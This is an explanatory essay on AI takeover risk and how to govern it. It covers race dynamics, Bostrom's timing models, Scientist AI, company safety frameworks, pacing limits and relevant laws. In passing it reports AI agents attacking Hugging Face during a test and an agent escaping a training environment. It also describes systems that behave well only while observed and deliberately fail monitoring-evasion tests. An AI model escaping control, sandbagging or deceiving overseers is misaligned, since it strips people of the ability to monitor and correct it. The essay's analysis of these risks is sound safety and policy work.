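People have been badly wrong about rivals before. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 it was becoming clear that Germany was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but nearly everybody else stayed. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google with AI. Some of its staff left in 2020 and 2021 and founded Anthropic because they wanted a more careful approach. Each new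 company may have been safer than the one it reacted to, but each also added to the number of companies developing AI.

The unilateralist's curse makes this worse. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named it in 2016. It arises when any one member of a group can act for all of them. Suppose ten developers could each release a system that would do great harm, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release is a good idea. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Every developer means well, but the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which each member of the group gives weight to what the others think and holds back if most of them would.

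The curse is weaker if the developers' mistakes aren't independent, and they may not be, since AI researchers read the same papers and socialize with each other. Shared mistakes make it less likely that exactly one company goes wrong, but more likely that they all do. Conformity can also block a good idea that most people misjudge. Even so, the curse is a serious problem for anyone who says "they'll do it anyway", because if ten companies each act on that prediction, they make it come true.

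Carlsmith's position is probably the best version of the race argument. He thinks the world is somewhat better with Anthropic in it, because a leading company can study powerful models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation, though he's less sure of this than he'd like to be. He is wary of justifications that depend on the company doing the right thing even when that would cripple its business. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

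This could justify Hubinger in staying, since he works on alignment, but it doesn't justify releasing a system that may well take over. Getting there first was meant to keep control out of worse hands, and a company can't do that once it has lost control of its own system.

### The lives lost by waiting

About 62 million people die every year, or 170,000 a day. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Anyone who wants to delay advanced AI has to take these deaths seriously.

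Bostrom states the argument most fully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ageing, rather than to Russian roulette. He deliberately considers only the interests of people already alive, so the paper isn't his overall verdict on what humanity should do.

His simplest model assumes that people now have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. At that death rate, the average person would live about another 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Building it then increases life expectancy as long as

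(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

where *p* is the chance of disaster. This holds for any *p* below about 97%.

That figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the limit would fall to 33%. The model also includes only two choices, building at once or never building, but almost nobody who wants a delay wants it to be permanent.

In Bostrom's later models, developers can wait while safety research reduces the risk. The models also account for people caring less about distant years, a better quality of life after superintelligence, each extra year being worth less than the one before, and giving priority to the worst off. He finds that even a high risk is often worth accepting, and that long delays make sense only in some conditions. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach the needed capability quickly and then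 pause briefly before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

A rough calculation shows why the answer varies so much. Suppose success would end nearly all deaths, failure would kill everyone, and 0.75% of the people now alive die in each year of waiting. Delaying another year then saves lives, on average, if research during that year cuts the chance of disaster by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

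| Chance of disaster if released today | Research cuts the risk by a fifth each year | Research cuts the risk by a twentieth each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release now | Release now |
| 10% | Wait 5 years, until the risk is 3.3% | Release now |
| 50% | Wait 12 years, until the risk is 3.4% | Wait 27 years, until the risk is 12.5% |

(The last figure is too long, because people now alive would be dying faster by then.)

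Anyone who expects a 10% risk and rapid progress in safety research should therefore want to wait several years, even if they care only about people alive today. Before Bostrom's paper appeared, Carlsmith had similarly concluded that even a completely selfish person would probably do better if superintelligence came at least a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends on how people build AI, and so rejects the idea that building it is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If he is right, time spent on safety is worth more and the case for haste is weaker.

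The most obvious objection to the paper is that it leaves out everyone who hasn't been born. Bostrom had already made that objection himself in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts all future lives, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Even counting just one future generation the size of the present one lengthens the best wait from five years to eight in the table's example of a 10% risk that falls by a fifth each year.

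The comparison with surgery also brings back the question of consent, because a surgeon who thinks an operation is worth the risk still has to ask the patient. A decision about superintelligence would affect 8.3 billion people, whose interests differ. A dying 80-year-old may want superintelligence this year at almost any risk, while the parents of a healthy six-year-old may prefer to wait twenty years. Bostrom's models can add up their prospects, but that doesn't give a company the right to choose for them.

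His advice to pause at the last moment has a more practical weakness, because it only works if the system stays contained. A model capable enough to be worth pausing over might escape before its developers finish studying it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, not after a release. A pause may have to begin while systems are still too weak to escape, even though safety researchers would learn more from stronger ones.

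Finally, the harm from delaying superintelligence depends on what benefits people could have in the meantime. If AI under human control could prevent half of all deaths, each year of delay would lead to half as many deaths, and the best wait in the same example would again be eight years instead of five.

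## What would avoiding a takeover require, and what are developers doing?

The more good AI can do while people still control it, the less they would lose by waiting for superintelligence. The most attractive way to avoid a takeover would therefore be to build AI that can help cure diseases but has no means of seizing power, or no reason to. If developers can't do that, they can stop before a system can defeat its overseers, or slow down until they know how to make it safe.

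| Step towards a takeover | What would block it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build a system that pursues goals | Build systems that answer questions and don't act | Companies and their customers want agents |
| The system is autonomous, general and highly intelligent | Never combine all three properties | The line is hard to draw, and products on sale already come close to it |
| It becomes able to defeat its overseers | Stop at set levels of capability until safeguards are ready | Nobody can measure either capability or safety very reliably |
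| Competition makes developers continue anyway | Slow down together | Rivals may cheat or refuse to join |

Reliable alignment would block a takeover at another point, by keeping training from giving a system the wrong goals. Nobody knows how to achieve it yet, so the measures in the table are partly ways to manage without it or to gain time to work on it.

### AI that explains but doesn't act

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a design they call Scientist AI. One part of it generates theories that might explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. If *D* is the data and *θ* is a theory, the probability of answer *y* to question *x* is

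P(*y* | *x*, *D*) = the sum, over all theories *θ*, of P(*y* | *x*, *θ*) × P(*θ* | *D*)

So every theory affects the answer in proportion to its probability given the data. Suppose the drug company's agent wants to order a new compound from a contract laboratory. A theory with a 90% probability implies a 0.1% chance of serious harm, and another with a 10% probability implies a 50% chance. The combined risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. A system that used only the most probable theory would estimate the risk at 0.1%. If the company blocks any action with more than a 1% risk, the Scientist AI's estimate would stop the order, while the other system's would let it through.

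Bengio and colleagues describe checking agents in this way as one of three uses for a Scientist AI. It could also help researchers work out how to build superintelligence safely, and help human scientists directly. For example, it might show the company's chemists which molecules are most likely to work and which experiment would teach them most, and people would do the rest.

A system that only estimates probabilities has no task that a shutdown would interrupt. It might still acquire a goal by accident, because predictions can affect outcomes. A published election forecast can affect the vote, for example, and a system rewarded for accurate forecasts might learn to make them come true. Bengio and colleagues would therefore keep real-world effects out of the training objective and have the system make predictions as if it didn't exist. They also argue that more computing power would make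 the system safer, because it would bring the system closer to the single best solution to their training objective. However, their paper is a research plan and includes no experiment in which such a system matches the best agents.

The design gives up the speed that led the drug company to hand over control, because its chemists would again be the slowest part of the process. A good predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. Someone could write a short program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the action most likely to make a trial succeed and carries out that action. So the design could keep a careful developer from building a dangerous agent by accident, but it can't stop someone from building one deliberately.

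### Two properties out of three

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, would permit more than this. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly intelligent in one field but does nothing by itself. A driverless car acts by itself but only drives. A chatbot can discuss almost anything, but it needs a person to act on what it writes. The drug company could keep much of the medical benefit by using a general adviser with no control over money or robots, alongside a laboratory robot limited to chemistry.

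But autonomy is a matter of degree, and users can increase it, for example by letting a chatbot run commands on a computer. Today's agents already have a good deal of all three properties, so companies would have to withdraw or weaken products that people pay for.

Computing power is easier to measure, and in 2025 Aguirre proposed a legal cap of 10<sup>27</sup> operations on training any one model. That limit is already out of date. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Better methods let developers train much more capable models with the same computing power, so a cap has to keep falling to have any effect.

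### What the companies have promised

Most leading developers instead rely on the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. The frameworks of the three leading American companies cover loss of control as follows.

| Framework | Trigger | Promised response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | AI that can do research better than any human scientist, or that for several months makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group; the board can reverse their decision |
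| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | AI that could speed up AI research to a destabilising degree, or that can get round basic oversight | Review the argument that the risk is acceptable before releasing the model or using it widely inside the company | Internal governance bodies |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | AI that people rely on heavily and that could secretly sabotage their work, or that greatly speeds up AI research | Publish regular reports on the risk; delay development if Anthropic leads the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant | The chief executive and a designated safety officer |

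OpenAI's promise to halt is the strongest in the table, but the company set no threshold for a model's ability to undermine safeguards or copy itself. It listed both only as subjects for research. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar protection, provided it announced the change and judged that doing so would not add much to the overall risk.

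Anthropic used to promise that it would pause training if its safeguards weren't ready. It made the promise conditional in 2026, arguing that stopping alone could leave the least careful companies in the lead. Amodei wrote in November that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which is a much stricter condition than doubting whether the next model is safe.

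At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that wants to use it, or sit on its board. Even so, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development after the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. Both pauses came after something had gone wrong, but a threshold is meant to make a company stop before that happens.

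Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios.

### Fourteen days

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Pachocki, Amodei and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down.

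The signatories asked for tools to slow AI development but didn't say when anyone should use them. They said competition kept them from slowing down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment that going slower would gain valuable time, "but no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

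In September Amodei proposed a plan with three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and a limit on the rate of progress. Governments would help them do this, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to be worth studying for this purpose, but that an extra year or two of alignment work now could greatly reduce the danger.

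The main proposal in his November follow-up is a law that would bar companies from using a much more capable new model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, and the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, explains that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a stolen copy.

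Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He calculates that if a takeover is six generations of Claude away, waiting 14 days after each would delay it by 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do, and tell the public why.

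The difference between 14 and 90 days matters a lot. If safety research cuts a 10% risk of disaster by a fifth each year, six waits of 14 days lower the risk to about 9.5%, while six waits of 90 days, almost a year and a half in total, lower it to about 7.2%. Both figures are probably too optimistic, because a company can keep using its older models for research during each wait. But even a short wait has an advantage that Häggström's comparison leaves out. It gives people a chance to find out what a new model is like before it helps to design the next one. Two weeks might be enough to discover reckless behaviour of the kind that Mythos 5 showed, but would not be enough to discover a system that behaves well whenever it might be under observation.

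### How much smarter than people?

On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future.

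*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) includes a passage saying that even a perfectly aligned system might be out of control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". This is close to Robert Sparrow's objection to a kind master, and is surprising in a statement from a company that is trying to build superintelligence.

As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They did suggest a way to measure progress, which Pachocki (2026) had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

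Language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model practises predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, then teaches it to solve problems, write code and behave like an assistant. Perplexity measures the result of the first stage. If a model gives probability *p*<sub>i</sub> to the piece of text that actually comes next, then over *N* pieces

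loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*<sub>i</sub>, and perplexity = *e*<sup>loss</sup>

A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2, so lower is better.

OpenAI published the logarithm of this score for 13 of its models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast. Companies rarely release such figures because doing so shows competitors where they stand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the disclosure but notes that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years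 must have come from post-training, which perplexity doesn't measure.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same objection on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and agreed that people must prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, but argued that a limit on loss alone would be a poor way to do it. In the figures Faisal gives, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between about 0.902 and 0.904, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many tests of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

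Developers could also cheat on a pre-training perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every word containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite even though it could be highly capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen et al. also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so capabilities could jump if the limit were relaxed or someone broke it.

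A perfect cap would at most halve the speed of progress, if the leading companies' models follow the same pattern as open ones. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared 19 models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, ability rose by 6.9 points a year on a similar index, against 13.3 points for the best open models overall. The slowdown may be smaller than this suggests, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into post-training.

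Larsen and colleagues still think companies should adopt the limit, because it would slow development and people could improve a weak standard over time. This seems right as long as nobody mistakes the limit for protection against takeover, because, as they suspect, today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Kaplan would rather combine a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The evasion tests bear most directly on takeover, but they are also the ones a deceptive system would have most reason to fail on purpose.

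### Laws and accords

Few binding rules mention loss of control. Druzin and colleagues observe that the European Union's AI Act requires a way to switch off certain systems safely but doesn't deal with a system that escapes. The code of practice that followed in July 2025 does cover loss of control. Companies that sign it must assess this risk for their most capable models, state beforehand how much risk they would accept, and not proceed with a model that exceeds that level. If a model copies its own weights to somewhere it shouldn't, they have five days to report it. Signing is voluntary, but the code is based on binding duties in the Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaching those duties. The code's main weakness is that each company proposes its own acceptable level of risk.

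California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, treats a model's escape from its developer's control as a catastrophic risk if the escape could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a plan for managing such risks, including those from models they use only internally. They must also report certain incidents within 15 days, including cases where a model, outside of a test, deceives its developer to evade monitoring. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the law doesn't require any developer to stop building AI models.

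SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. By Anthropic's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below that line, though they are far more capable than any model the legislators had seen. A state agency must review the definition every year, but only from 2027, after those models have been released. The European threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more models.

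The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Amodei says it encourages steps like his embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz quotes Altman as writing that companies agreed under it to establish standards and best practices for making their systems safer. Evaluators are useful only if they have something definite to check, so their usefulness depends largely on what those standards require.

### Who gains from a slowdown?

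Critics say that rules like these protect the companies that already lead, which can more easily afford the audits and reports and which help write the standards. Some legal scholars would rather let courts deal with harms case by case, partly because an industry can capture a regulator that is created too early. That approach works for faulty products, but a court can't do much after a takeover, so the rules for preventing one have to come first.

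Companies' actions also deserve attention while they propose limits. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Brockman was among the biggest donors to a political fund that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. The fund's lobbying and his November proposal can't easily both succeed.

Unlike an audit, a limit on capability is hardest on the leader, which has to wait at the limit while its rivals catch up. So the stronger complaint against limits is the opposite one, that slowing down helps rivals. A developer with a six-month lead would lose half of it in a single 90-day wait if its competitors ignored the rule. This is why Altman and Brockman want shared limits, and why Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days.

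China is the hardest case. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* distinguishes holding back Chinese AI from making a deal, and notes that Amodei wants both. He would restrict chip exports and tighten security at American laboratories. He would also seek an agreement that bans some dangerous uses, requires tests before release and limits how fast AI may improve itself. Export controls might give the United States more to bargain with, but they also give China a reason to suspect that the agreement is meant to keep it behind. That suspicion matters less the more the two sides can verify, but nobody has yet shown how to verify a limit on training methods.

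### If everyone kept every promise

If every company did all that it has agreed to do, outside evaluators would have a good chance of preventing careless accidents like those of July 2026. An evaluator might have noticed that a supposedly isolated test was connected to the internet. Reports to officials in Brussels and Sacramento would make it harder for companies to hide near misses.

These measures would do much less against a capable system that behaves well until it can win. Nearly all of them rely on people seeing a warning and the company deciding it is serious enough to stop. OpenAI's promised halt and the European code come closest to a barrier, but the company still assesses its own model.

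A shared limit on capability would be much better protection, because a system that can't defeat its overseers can't take over, whatever its goals. To work, the limit would have to cover finished models as well as pretraining, apply inside companies before release, and bind every developer able to reach it. It would also have to stay in place until someone had shown that the next level was safe. OpenAI's proposal could become such a limit, but it doesn't yet have a numerical threshold or anyone to enforce it.

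Even a perfect limit on capability wouldn't prevent a gradual handover. Banks, ministries and courts could all hand their decisions to systems well below any threshold discussed here. People would have to keep the authority to overrule those systems and enough skill to do the work without them. Airlines have pilots practise flying by hand to maintain this kind of skill.
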